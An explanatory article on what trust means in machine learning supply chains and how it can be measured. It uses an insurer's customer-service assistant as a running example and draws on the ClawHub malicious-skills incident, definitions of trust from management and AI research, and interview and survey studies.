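# Defining and measuring trust in machine learning supply chains

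## What is a machine learning supply chain?

A machine learning supply chain is the network of organisations, data, models, code and services behind a working machine learning system. (The phrase can also mean the use of AI to run warehouses and shipping.) Such chains are fairly new. As Hopkins, Cen and colleagues recount in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to collect the data, pick a model, train it and test it. Then public datasets such as ImageNet meant that researchers no longer had to collect their own data, and paid services took over much of the labelling. After 2022, businesses could adapt general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama, so few had to train a large model from scratch. Hopkins and colleagues regard the change as the sign of a healthy, specialising industry, but it also leaves firms dependent on work they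 have not seen.

Definitions of the machine learning supply chain differ in what they include. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, includes the operations from gathering a dataset through training and evaluation to running the finished service. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), by Cesarano and Monperrus, defines the chain as the software components that produce, transform, store and serve a system's data and models. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025), by Sheh and Geappen, addresses buyers in fields such as healthcare and law. It includes every party that influences the system's final output, even a company that only hosts a file. This broadest definition suits a discussion of trust because a host that can replace a file can change what the system does.

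### An insurer buys an assistant

Suppose an insurer buys a customer-service assistant from a software firm to answer policyholders' typed questions about their cover and claims. A second company, the tuning firm, made the model inside the assistant. It downloaded a laboratory's base model (a general model from which others are made) from a public hub and adapted it using sample conversations that an annotation company had written and labelled.

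In training, a program gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of data. A large language model has billions of weights. A developer can store a model's weights in files and pass them on. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A model hub is a website that stores and distributes models and datasets. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts over 3 million models and 1 million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*.

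The things that pass along this chain are its artifacts. Each has a supplier, and someone makes a decision about it.

| Artifact | Supplier | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, books and other raw data | Writers, publishers and website owners | The laboratory chooses what to collect and what to filter out |
| Base model's weights | The laboratory | The laboratory decides when to release them, and on what licence |
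| Downloadable copy of the base model | The hub | The hub decides what to host, scan and remove |
| Labelled conversations | The annotation company | The company sets its annotators' instructions; the tuning firm accepts or rejects the result |
| Fine-tuned weights | The tuning firm | The tuning firm picks a base model and a dataset, and judges when the result is fit to release |
| The assistant: code, standing instructions, output filters | The software firm | The software firm adopts the model, configures it and decides when to update |
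| Policy documents and claims records | The insurer | The insurer buys the assistant, connects its records, and keeps or withdraws the service |

Upstream in this chain means nearer to the raw data and the base model, and downstream means nearer to the policyholder. Sheh and Geappen sort the parties by role (creator, aggregator, host, integrator, developer, user), and one organisation can hold several roles. In their example, a hospital that lets a chatbot read its records becomes a creator of the chatbot's data. The insurer, at the downstream end, is likewise a supplier as well as a customer, and an outdated policy document it supplies can produce a wrong answer even if every upstream supplier did good work.

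Some of the decisions in the table are easy to miss. One is which base model to download, since a model's name may not identify it. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Trevor Stalnaker examined 760,460 models on the hub as of July 2024 and found 16,477 cases in which developers had named a base model without naming its owner. "Roberta-base" probably means the popular model from Facebook's researchers, but 39 other models on the hub had the same name. Another such decision is compression. The software firm may quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the compressed model keeps its old name while its numerical behaviour changes. The insurer's customers may therefore talk to a slightly different model from the one the tuning firm tested.

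Hopkins and colleagues describe such chains as a directed graph with a set of nodes V, one for each component, and a set of edges E, each running from one component to another that someone used it to make. The fine-tuned model has two parents, the base model and the labelled conversations, and the laboratory's raw data is a more distant ancestor. A firm generally knows the parents of its own product, sometimes the grandparents, and seldom the whole graph. If the annotation company used the laboratory's base model to draft its sample conversations without disclosing it, the graph would have another edge, from the base model to the labelled conversations. The tuning firm would believe that its two components were independent, but an error in the base model might also affect the data meant to improve it.

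The graph can also contain loops. If the software firm sends records of customers' chats back to the tuning firm as new training data, the tuning firm can train the assistant's own mistakes back into it.

### How the chain differs from ordinary software

Machine learning supply chains resemble software supply chains, in which programmers build products from packages that strangers publish. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, in slides for *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, draw the two chains in much the same way, with "Train" in place of "Build". *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes the trade in models as increasingly like the trade in software packages. The machine learning chain also contains a software chain. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, traced their dependencies,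 and counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The insurer's assistant therefore has all the old problems of software, in addition to any that come from the model.

The model brings new problems, the first of which is that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. Cesarano and Monperrus divide artifacts into symbolic ones, such as code and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, and trained ones, whose behaviour a reader cannot work out by inspection alone. An engineer at the software firm can find the line in the assistant's code that hands an angry customer to a human, but she cannot find a number in the weights that makes the model misstate a policy's exclusions. Buyers often cannot read commercial programs either, but the makers of those programs have readable source code. The laboratory has no equivalent for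 its weights, so even an honest and fully open supplier cannot give the insurer a written account of everything the model will do.

Training data also determine much of the behavior that code determines in other software. If the annotation company told its staff to prefer short, confident answers, the assistant will tend to give such answers about disputed claims, though no programmer wrote that rule. The data can change without anyone deciding to change them. Sheh and Geappen explain that many web-scale datasets are lists of links, and the pages behind the links can change or disappear after the list is published. Bad data can also spread to many later models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Cesarano and Monperrus,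 nobody could list all the generators that developers had since derived from it.

Outsiders can rarely check a model by repeating its training. A software maker can arrange its build so that anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets an identical file. Anyone who gets a different file knows there was a mistake or tampering. Training is harder to repeat exactly because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order varies with how the chips schedule their work. These small differences grow over millions of training steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

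The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), however, lists reproducible builds among the protections for models in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries. In a reproducible build, the developer releases the ingredients and instructions, and the user makes the model and compares checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents). This can work for steps such as converting a model between file formats, which Cesarano and Monperrus agree usually give the same output each time. Their objection seems right for the training itself, at least at the scale of a modern base model. Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable on a fixed set of machines, though this slows training, but few buyers could afford to retrain the model anyway.

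The last difference is that faults are harder to trace. Hopkins and colleagues compare modular products to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and AI components to ingredients in a blended soup. It is hard to tell from the fine-tuned model alone what the base model contributed and what the labelled conversations did. In their formal version of this idea, different combinations of upstream steps can produce the same behaviour in the final component, so the behaviour does not identify its causes. If the assistant starts giving bad advice, the insurer may not be able to establish whose work was at fault.

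Ordinary software with a mismatched part tends to crash or raise an error, but an AI system with a mismatched part usually goes on producing plausible answers, so its user may not notice bad advice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test from the early days of GPT-4 in which the model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Customers used the model through OpenAI's own servers and had no earlier version to return to and no public list of changes. Because a supplier may change a model without changing its name, trust in the earlier model may not be justified for the later one.

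### What misplaced trust costs

Early in 2026, users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, learned that a marketplace listing gave little assurance that an add-on was safe. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and connect it to their email, calendars and files. They extend it with add-ons called skills from a marketplace, ClawHub. The security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then listed and judged 341 of them malicious, about one in eight. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign. By 16 February, the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, a smaller share of the total. Some of the malicious skills found later posed as security scanners, which cautious users might have installed for protection.

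The main campaign's malware stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and keys that give access to other machines. Users had few ways to tell good skills from bad ones. According to Bhardwaj's *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), ClawHub required no formal review or signature before publication, and an installed skill ran with all the agent's privileges.

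Koi sells protection against this kind of threat, so other counts are worth checking. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, and that Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills were spreading the same password-stealing program. Bhardwaj cites Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 malicious packages in the marketplace's historical repository. The totals differ partly because the firms looked at different collections at different times. There is good evidence that the attack happened and that it was large, but Koi doesn't report the number of victims, so its figures measure how many malicious skills were on offer and not how much damage they did.

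Skills were relatively easy to audit because they are mostly code and written instructions, which an auditor could open and read. If the harm had been in a model's weights, a comparable audit would have had to rely far more on testing the model's behaviour, with no assurance that the tests would find the harm.

### The decisions a measure would serve

Trusting a supplier or a model can mean several things. The practical need to measure trust is clearer, because people along the supply chain already make decisions that depend on such a measure.

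The software firm has to choose a supplier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to obtain data and models from "trusted and reputable providers where possible", which leaves open how to identify them. A ranking might be enough, because the firm needs to know whether one tuning firm is a better choice than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

The same guidance recommends that organisations quarantine and test outside data before use, then test models at the start and periodically afterwards. Testing costs money, so a firm would like to do less of it for suppliers that have earned some confidence. A ranking of suppliers cannot justify testing less, because even the top-ranked supplier may be careless. The firm needs a minimum level of trustworthiness, below which it always tests, and evidence that this level is meaningful for the task.

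A contract term needs to be based on facts that both sides can check. Sheh and Geappen imagine the hospital's chatbot switching without notice from a specialised medical model to a general one whenever the medical model is unavailable. The hospital could forbid the silent switch and require the chatbot to show clearly when it is running without the medical model. The insurer could set the same terms for the software firm, and could also require notice before any change of base model. Such terms don't need a general trust score, but they do need someone to record which model answered which customer.

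An underwriter who covers the insurer, or any other buyer, against an assistant's mistakes has to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. The underwriter can't set a premium from the tuning firm's B grade until someone has studied the claims that followed from using B-grade suppliers. That evidence may still be far off, since even a full audit of the ClawHub marketplace counted malicious skills but did not measure any resulting losses.

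Lawmakers have the hardest task because their rules must hold for chains of every shape. Hopkins and colleagues analyze a law that requires a company to explain its automated decisions. When each firm builds its explanation on those it receives from upstream, the error can grow exponentially with the number of links. They conclude that lawmakers must either keep chains short and narrow or require every upstream firm to meet an accuracy standard that gets stricter as the chain grows. A legal minimum trust score could have the same problem, and it would give every supplier a reason to raise its score in whatever way is easiest.

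## What does it mean to trust a supplier or a model?

When the insurer's claims manager says she trusts the assistant, she may mean she is willing to let it answer customers unsupervised. She may also mean that she expects its answers to be right, that she has chosen to use it, or that she believes it will do what the software firm promised. Researchers have defined trust in each of these ways. According to *The Meanings of Trust*, a paper on trust in management, this lack of agreement makes it hard to compare studies of trust. The disagreement also affects buyers, because a measure based on one definition may be useless for a decision that depends on another.

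### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the trustee to do a particular thing that matters to her, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control the trustee. The claims manager trusts the assistant in this sense if she is willing to let its answers go out unread. If a clerk approves every answer first, the insurer is much less vulnerable and needs less trust.

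Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. In this model of trust, the trustor acts only if her trust is greater than the risk she sees in the situation, which she judges without considering what she knows about the trustee. The manager might therefore let the assistant explain office hours but not handle disputed claims, where a mistake could end in court, while trusting the software firm just as much.

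Her willingness depends partly on how readily she trusts people in general, and partly on three qualities she perceives in the trustee:

- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. The tuning firm may be excellent at training models and know nothing about insurance law.
- **Benevolence** is a wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit. The software firm would show it by reporting a fault that the insurer would never have noticed, even if the report might cost it the renewal.
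- **Integrity** means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A supplier that always puts profit first is consistent, but it lacks integrity in this sense unless the insurer accepts that principle.

A supplier can have one quality without the others. For example, an annotation company can mean well but spoil the data because its staff are untrained. The qualities also become visible at different times. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because someone new to the relationship can learn about it from third parties but can judge benevolence only by dealing with the trustee.

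This is a problem in a long supply chain, because the insurer can build up a history with the software firm but never deals with the annotation company and may not know that it exists. Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only to an identifiable other party. By that definition, the insurer neither trusts nor distrusts the annotation company, though it is exposed to the company's mistakes. Mayer and colleagues also developed their model of trust for relationships within organisations, and they warn that it may not carry over to other settings.

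### Trust as a probability and as a decision

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a simpler definition in 1988. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives it as the subjective probability with which one person expects another to perform an action that the first person's welfare depends on. Gambetta's own wording, quoted by Mayer and colleagues, adds that the probability must be "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation".

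Suppose the manager gives a probability of 0.98 that the assistant will correctly say whether a policy covers a burst pipe. If only 900 of its next 1,000 such answers are right, she was overconfident. She can use results like these to correct a probability, which is a large advantage over a general statement of willingness.

The probability doesn't capture why the trustee will act as hoped. The insurer may be almost certain that the software firm won't sell its customers' chat logs, but only because the contract sets a heavy penalty for it. Gambetta's definition counts this as trust. Mayer and colleagues would call it cooperation under control, which can exist without trust. The difference matters when the control weakens, for instance if the software firm is close to bankruptcy and no longer fears the penalty.

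Jøsang distinguishes reliability trust, his term for Gambetta's kind of trust, from decision trust, which is the willingness to depend on something in a given situation. In his example, a person who thinks an old rope might break refuses to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but uses it in a real fire when there is no other way out. The rope is no more reliable in the real fire, but staying in the building is much worse.

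The insurer's decision can be illustrated with invented figures. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, and suppose that each correct answer saves £4 of staff time and each wrong one costs £L. The expected value of letting the assistant answer is then 4p − L(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.98 in all of the following cases. If a wrong answer about office hours costs £10, the assistant is worth £3.72 per question. If a wrong answer about an exclusion costs £1,000, the expected value is −£16.08, and the manager should give those questions to her staff. After a flood, when the phone lines are jammed and every unanswered customer costs the insurer £20, she would do better to let the assistant answer those questions too, because the expected loss of £16.08 is less than £20.

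Some decisions don't fit the formula. Jøsang cites Falcone and Castelfranchi's point that a person may find a possible loss intolerable no matter how unlikely it is or how large the payoff. For an insurer, leaking medical records might be such a loss.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that if reliability, utility and risk already explain the decision, economists should drop the word "trust" and reserve it for personal relationships such as love. Jøsang replies that trust research adds methods for collecting, processing and sharing evidence about strangers. His reply defends the methods well but leaves Williamson's objection to the word largely unanswered.

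### Trust that a contract will hold

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in AI. A person H trusts a model M to keep a contract C if H believes that M is capable of keeping C and accepts vulnerability to what M does. If H sees no risk, there is no trust. A contract is any stated or implied expectation about the model's behaviour. For example, the assistant might have one contract to give each policy's exclusions as written and a second never to reveal one customer's claims to another.

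Even the expectation that a model is "correct" needs more detail. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation of the model then reveals a pattern in its errors, so users can tell which cases it probably gets right. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but users now have grounds to trust it on those cases. Similarly, an assistant that is right 90% of the time is more useful to the insurer if all its mistakes concern travel policies, because staff can answer the travel questions themselves.

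This definition helps in a supply chain because expectations often differ from link to link. The laboratory may have promised only a model that writes fluent English, and the tuning firm a model that converses politely. The insurer assumes the model will describe cover accurately, which nobody upstream promised. Jacovi and Miller want developers to state their contracts openly for this reason. But stating a contract doesn't make it sensible to trust it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person's belief that an AI system will uphold a contract may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the system is.

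Jacovi and Miller describe two ways in which trust in a model can be well founded. A user may understand how the model reaches its decisions and find that reasoning acceptable, or may see it behave well in an evaluation that resembles real use. Since nobody can read a model's weights like source code, buyers depend mostly on evaluations. They therefore also need to trust the evaluations and whoever chose the test questions.

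### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Suppose the assistant answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly, but the manager refuses to use it because an earlier chatbot embarrassed the company. The assistant is trustworthy for this activity even though she doesn't trust it.

She might equally trust a poor assistant because it has a polished screen. In a similar example, Jacovi and Miller note that good interfaces and good models often go together because both cost money, but a good interface doesn't improve the model's predictions. They cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

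Relying on someone or something means acting in a way that depends on them, with or without trust. A night-shift clerk relies on an AI assistant without trusting it if he thinks it is often wrong but passes its answers on because customers are waiting and nobody else is on duty. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken et al., 2019) likewise notes that people may use an AI service they don't fully trust if they feel they have no alternative.

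In Jøsang's rope example, climbing down the rope in a real fire counts as trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust. Their view is safer for anyone measuring trust in suppliers, because if using a product were enough to show trust, a monopoly would look like the most trusted supplier in the market. Jøsang's definition also requires a feeling of relative security, but sales figures don't measure that.

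Calibrated trust matches the trustee's trustworthiness. If the insurer's staff expect the assistant to be right 98% of the time about home policies and 70% of the time about travel policies, and those figures are right, their trust is calibrated. Because the match could be luck, Jacovi and Miller also ask whether trust is warranted, meaning that the model's trustworthiness caused the trust. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If the staff still expect 98% accuracy on home policies after engineers have made the model worse, their trust was unwarranted, even if 98% was correct before the change.

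This test suits models better than suppliers. An experimenter can swap in a weaker model during a trial with invented customers, but can't make a real laboratory less honest to see whether its buyers notice. Jacovi and Miller restrict the idea of warranted trust to AI. They observe that bad luck complicates the judgement with people, since a capable and willing person may fail to keep a promise because of a cold.

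### Who trusts whom, to do what, and when

Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" In sociology, Robbins (2016) similarly defines trust as a belief about another person's trustworthiness "with respect to a particular matter at hand". Trust is therefore a relation between at least a trustor, a trustee and an activity. In a supply chain, trust also depends on time, because suppliers change their models, so we can write it as T(trustor, trustee, activity, time).

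Let the value of T be the probability that the trustor gives to the trustee's doing the activity properly. Two insurers are considering the same assistant in the same month:

- T(insurer, assistant, stating exclusions, October) = 0.97
- T(rival insurer, assistant, stating exclusions, October) = 0.80

The insurer has checked 1,000 of the assistant's answers about its own policies and found 30 mistakes. The rival has seen ten correct answers in a demonstration, all to questions the seller chose, and has had mixed experience with similar products. Both values are reasonable given what each company knows. If the two companies had similar policies and shared their evidence, the values should move closer together.

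Other differences in trust would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. If the software firm repairs faults within a day for its largest customer and within a month for everyone else, the largest customer is right to trust it more than the others do to make urgent repairs.

Trust depends just as much on the activity and the time. Jacovi and Miller quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones. He becomes wary again after every upgrade. If the assistant scores 0.97 for stating exclusions and 0.55 for calculating payouts, the average of 0.76 is too low for exclusions and too high for payouts.

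A single figure attached to a model therefore omits who is trusting the model, for what activity, and when. A developer could do better by reporting that a dated version of the model stated exclusions correctly in 97% of 1,000 published test questions. This report includes the activity and the time, and is useful evidence of trustworthiness. It still omits the trustor, so each buyer has to judge whether its own customers ask similar questions and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

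### Trusting the model or the people behind it

Scholars disagree about whether an artifact can be a trustee. Mayer and colleagues reserve trust for parties that act by their own will. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. The philosopher Annette Baier similarly distinguishes trust from reliance on inanimate objects, such as a stool. People may feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but not by a stool that breaks, because they never thought the stool had intentions.

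On this view, the insurer trusts the software firm but only relies on the model. The best argument for this view is that benevolence and integrity have no clear meaning for a file of numbers, which can't wish the insurer well or keep to a principle under pressure. Toreini and colleagues write that people can assess a black-box algorithm only by its results, so they have to judge benevolence and integrity indirectly, through the organisation that develops or applies it. The view also keeps responsibility with a firm that can bear it, because the insurer can demand an explanation or compensation from the firm.

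Jøsang takes the opposite position and allows almost anything as a trustee, including a cryptographic key, which a person may trust to be authentic. The best argument for this position is that someone can know the people who made an artifact without knowing how it will behave. An honest and skilled laboratory can release a good model and a bad one in the same year. The insurer could know everything about the laboratory's character and still not know whether this model misstates exclusions. If the tuning firm downloaded the base model under an ambiguous name, the firm may not even know who made it.

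Jacovi and Miller also accept trust in AI, but for a weaker reason: people attribute intentions to it. Whether someone can trust an AI therefore depends on how they see it. A clerk who feels that the assistant understands him can trust it, while an engineer who has the same evidence but regards it as a machine can only rely on it. This distinction is of little use to a buyer who wants to know how often the assistant is wrong. *Trust*, a philosophical paper, takes a middle position. Both parties must be agents that can act on their own initiative, but they need not be moral agents, and the trustee need not act intentionally. A language model might meet these conditions, but a folder of training data would not.

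Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "trust", and a buyer can avoid it by recording trust in firms separately from trust in artifacts. T(insurer, software firm, reporting faults, this year) is a judgement about people, including their benevolence and integrity. T(insurer, assistant, stating exclusions, October) is a judgement about what an artifact can do. Jacovi and Miller make a similar distinction when they treat trusting a model because of its developer as trust between people, by proxy. An honest firm with a faulty model would score high on the first entry and low on the second, and a combined score would hide which needed attention.

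### The chain of trust

A model's behaviour also depends on work that was finished long before anyone used it. Toreini and colleagues introduced the term "chain of trust" for the way trust concerns arise at every stage of a machine learning system's life. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sort the stages into two groups. The data-centric stages are collecting data, preparing them, and extracting features, which means choosing the aspects of the data that the model will use. The model-centric stages are training, testing and inference, the use of the finished model on new cases. (A large language model learns most of its features for itself, so in the insurer's chain feature extraction largely merges into training.)

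Concerns differ by stage. For data, Toreini and colleagues mainly discuss privacy, consent and misuse. The annotation company would raise such a concern if it copied its sample conversations from real customers' chats without permission. For models, the main fears are unfair, opaque and unaccountable decisions. Evidence of ability doesn't remove those fears, because a fast and accurate assistant can still treat some groups of policyholders worse than others.

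The stages also affect each other, sometimes after a delay. If the tuning firm removes biased examples while preparing its data, the model may be fairer, but policyholders will trust it more only when they notice better answers or read about the change. They can also go on trusting a faulty model for months if the fault is hidden. Sudden failures such as data breaches can damage trust at any stage, and Toreini and colleagues add that an organisation's response may matter as much as the failure.

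*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, identifies the chain of trust as the most important finding in the work it covers on how people perceive trust in AI. "Finding" overstates it somewhat, because Toreini and colleagues derived the framework from existing theory, and it includes no estimate of how much each stage affects anyone's trust. The framework's links are tasks, whereas the links of a supply chain are organisations and artifacts. The tuning firm and the software firm may both test the assistant, so we can't identify the trustee in a concern about "testing" until someone records which firm ran which test.

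### What each definition implies for measurement

The definitions lead to different measurements, even for the same insurer and the same assistant.

| Definition | What to measure | How the insurer could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues: willingness to be vulnerable | An attitude | Ask the manager which answers she would let the assistant send unread |
| Gambetta: subjective probability | A probability | Ask her how many of the next 100 answers will be right, then count |
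| Jøsang: decision trust | A choice | Record which questions she gives to the assistant, what is at stake and what else she could do |
| Jacovi and Miller: belief that a contract will hold | A belief, and separately a property of the trustee | Ask staff whether the assistant will give exclusions as written, and test whether it can |

For most decisions along the chain, the trustworthiness of a supplier or model matters more than people's attitudes toward it. An underwriter, for example, pays for the assistant's mistakes however much people trusted it. Those attitudes still matter because they affect how carefully people check the assistant's work, and so how many mistakes reach customers.

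Mayer and colleagues consider trust itself the hardest part of their model to measure. They recommend using a survey or similar method to measure the willingness to be vulnerable, and observation to measure the risks people actually take. They count close monitoring as a sign of not taking a risk. In a supply chain, that sign is ambiguous. If the tuning firm inspects every delivery from the annotation company, it may distrust the company, or it may require its staff to inspect every supplier's work.

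## Can trust be measured by studying people?

The simplest way to learn why the tuning firm inspects every delivery from the annotation company is to ask the firm's staff. Interviews can bring out reasons the researcher had not thought of, but the answers are hard to compare. Questionnaires give comparable numbers, but only on questions chosen in advance. Researchers can also observe what people choose instead of relying on what they say, but two people may make the same choice for different reasons.

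### Interviews along the chain

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 practitioners in 12 private organisations that supply or use large language models. Participants included engineers, lawyers, product managers, designers and customer-service agents. Each interview lasted between thirty minutes and an hour, and the recordings totalled more than 3,600 minutes.

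The researchers first recruited their own professional contacts and found more participants through them. Later, they sought more people in roles that seemed important, such as user-experience researchers, who often distrusted engineering teams. To avoid prompting participants to talk about trust, they asked first about daily work, problems with AI and dealings with others in the supply chain. They asked more about trust when a participant brought it up.

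The researchers analysed the transcripts by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages. They coded anything surprising, each trustor, trustee and trust activity, the trustor's hopes and fears, and any sign of ability, benevolence or integrity. They then grouped related codes and combined the groups into broader themes, repeating the process as new interviews came in. One researcher conducted all the interviews and coded all the transcripts. A second also coded the first five, and the two reconciled their results.

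Trust ran both upstream and downstream. Customers trusted suppliers to explain the limits of their products, and suppliers trusted customers to keep to the intended uses, add safeguards and not attack the model to extract private information. One supplier let customers try an unfinished service without checking that every tester knew its limits, because it had no time to explain them and trusted the customers to do so. A full record of trust in the insurer's chain would therefore include T(software firm, insurer, telling staff the assistant's limits, October) as well as the insurer's trust in its suppliers.

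People often relied on their trust in a company instead of examining its model. A consultant at one supplier said customers adopted its AI in large part because they trusted the company. Some of that trust predated the supplier's language models. A long record of good conventional software is some evidence of a firm's integrity, but weak evidence that its new chatbot is accurate. A product manager at a customer firm admitted to trusting a supplier blindly after a long relationship, and wondered whether "trust but verify" would be better. Twelve other participants said they trusted an artifact only if they could trust both its technical properties and the organisations involved.

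People also assumed that somebody else had done the checking, or would do it later. A product manager at a supplier described "some inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line", and added that the problem sometimes never gets addressed. If the laboratory expects the tuning firm to test for harmful advice, and the tuning firm expects the software firm to, the insurer may receive a model that nobody has tested for this, even though every supplier was confident in it. The chains in the study involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, so few participants could have known who had checked what.

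Some people relied on organisations they distrusted. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to competing interests and a lack of alternatives, but their clearest examples are thirteen people at supplier firms who distrusted their employers because of the ethics of the firms' AI services, yet stayed to keep their jobs. The study has less direct evidence of buyers staying with suppliers they distrust. A buyer with no other supplier is in a similar position to an employee with no other job offer, but it would take interviews with such buyers to show how often they stay with a supplier they distrust.

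The sample was also lopsided. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two companies that supply language models, 34 of them at the same company. Only one participant worked for an insurer, and none worked for a developer of base models. Three of the five authors worked for ServiceNow, a business software company, and some participants worked for the authors' organisations or related ones. The researchers promised that the answers would not affect any organisation involved, but people may still hesitate to criticise their employer to a colleague.

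The study used a convenience sample, so we can't infer from its thirteen distrustful employees what share of the industry's workers distrust their employers. The number is hard to interpret even within the sample, because the interviewers adapted their questions to each person's role. An employee who expressed no distrust may have trusted the company, or may just have talked about something else. The study is good evidence that these patterns exist, and it gives later researchers specific things to count.

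An earlier report on the project, *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024), covered the same number of participants but only ten organisations, and its authors were still analysing the transcripts. One of its observations deserves a follow-up. Suppliers gave their customers many signs of trustworthiness, such as research papers and ethical principles, but the researchers found no such signs from the companies that adopted the models to their employees or end users.

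### Questionnaires for buyers and suppliers

Management researchers have measured trust between companies for decades, mostly with surveys. Zaheer and Harris (2006), in *Interorganizational Trust*, define this trust as the extent to which the members of one organisation collectively trust another, and warn against treating an organisation as a person. Someone has to answer a survey on a company's behalf, and the insurer's claims manager and its lawyer might give quite different answers about the same software firm.

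A buyer may also trust a supplier's salesman more than the supplier, or the reverse. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) tested this distinction in *Does Trust Matter?*, using a sample of 107 buyer-supplier relationships in electrical equipment manufacturing. They measured trust with survey questions about reliability, predictability and fairness.

Surveys of this kind use multi-item scales, which ask several questions about one attitude and combine the answers, so that a misreading of any single question matters less. A later study, *Mutual and Exclusive*, measured the same two kinds of trust with five statements each. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, the statements were:

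| Trust in the firm | Trust in the contact person |
|---|---|
| It has always negotiated fairly with us | They have always negotiated fairly with me |
| It may take chances to profit at our expense (reversed) | They would look after my interests even at a cost |
| We can't fully rely on its promises (reversed) | They act as I expect |
| We hesitate to deal with it when specifications are vague (reversed) | I would feel betrayed if they performed badly |
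| It is trustworthy | They are trustworthy |

Agreement with a reversed statement indicates less trust, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 8. Suppose the claims manager answers 6, 3, 2, 5 and 6 about the software firm. After reversal, her scores are 6, 5, 6, 3 and 6, which average 5.2. Her lowest score is for the statement about vague specifications. Vague specifications are a serious worry for someone buying a language model, because no contract can specify the right answer to every question a customer might ask.

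Zaheer and colleagues analysed their data with a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, including those involving attitudes that researchers can't observe directly. They found that trust in the firm and trust in the person were related but distinct, and played different roles in negotiation and in how well the exchange performed. The results partly supported their predictions that trust would improve performance, though the link differed slightly from the one they had proposed.

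The distinction between trusting a person and trusting their company also matters in AI supply chains. A consultant interviewed by Balayn and colleagues believed that truthful answers about the model made customers trust both the consultant and the company. But if the software firm's helpful account manager leaves, the insurer may find that it trusted her and not her employer.

The evidence on whether trust improves results is mixed. Gulati and Sytch (2008) summarise research that associates higher trust with cheaper negotiations, less conflict and better information sharing. The studies that Zaheer and Harris review include one from 1994 that found trust helped to predict a partnership's success, measured by sales and satisfaction, and one from 1996 that found no support for a link between trust and growth in sales and market share. Even where a link exists, a survey taken at one time can't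 easily show whether trust improved results or good results increased trust.

Studies are hard to compare because they seldom use the same scale. McEvily and Tortoriello (2010), in *Measuring trust in organisational research*, reviewed 171 papers published over 48 years and found 129 different measures of trust. They could verify only 24 cases where researchers had reused a validated measure word for word. Comparing the claims manager's 5.2 with a 5.2 from a study that asked different questions therefore tells us little.

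One side's answers can't stand for the whole relationship either. The insurer may think it has a close partnership with the software firm, while the software firm sees it as an awkward customer. Graebner, Lumineau and Fudge Kamal (2020) describe an early study of wholesalers and retailers in which the correlation between the two sides' answers was only 0.166, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers who ran it thought the two sides were less likely to agree about sentiments such as trust than about structural matters such as how formal the relationship was. In a 1997 survey, packaging firms and their customers rated the mutual trust between them, and the two sides' ratings were not significantly correlated.

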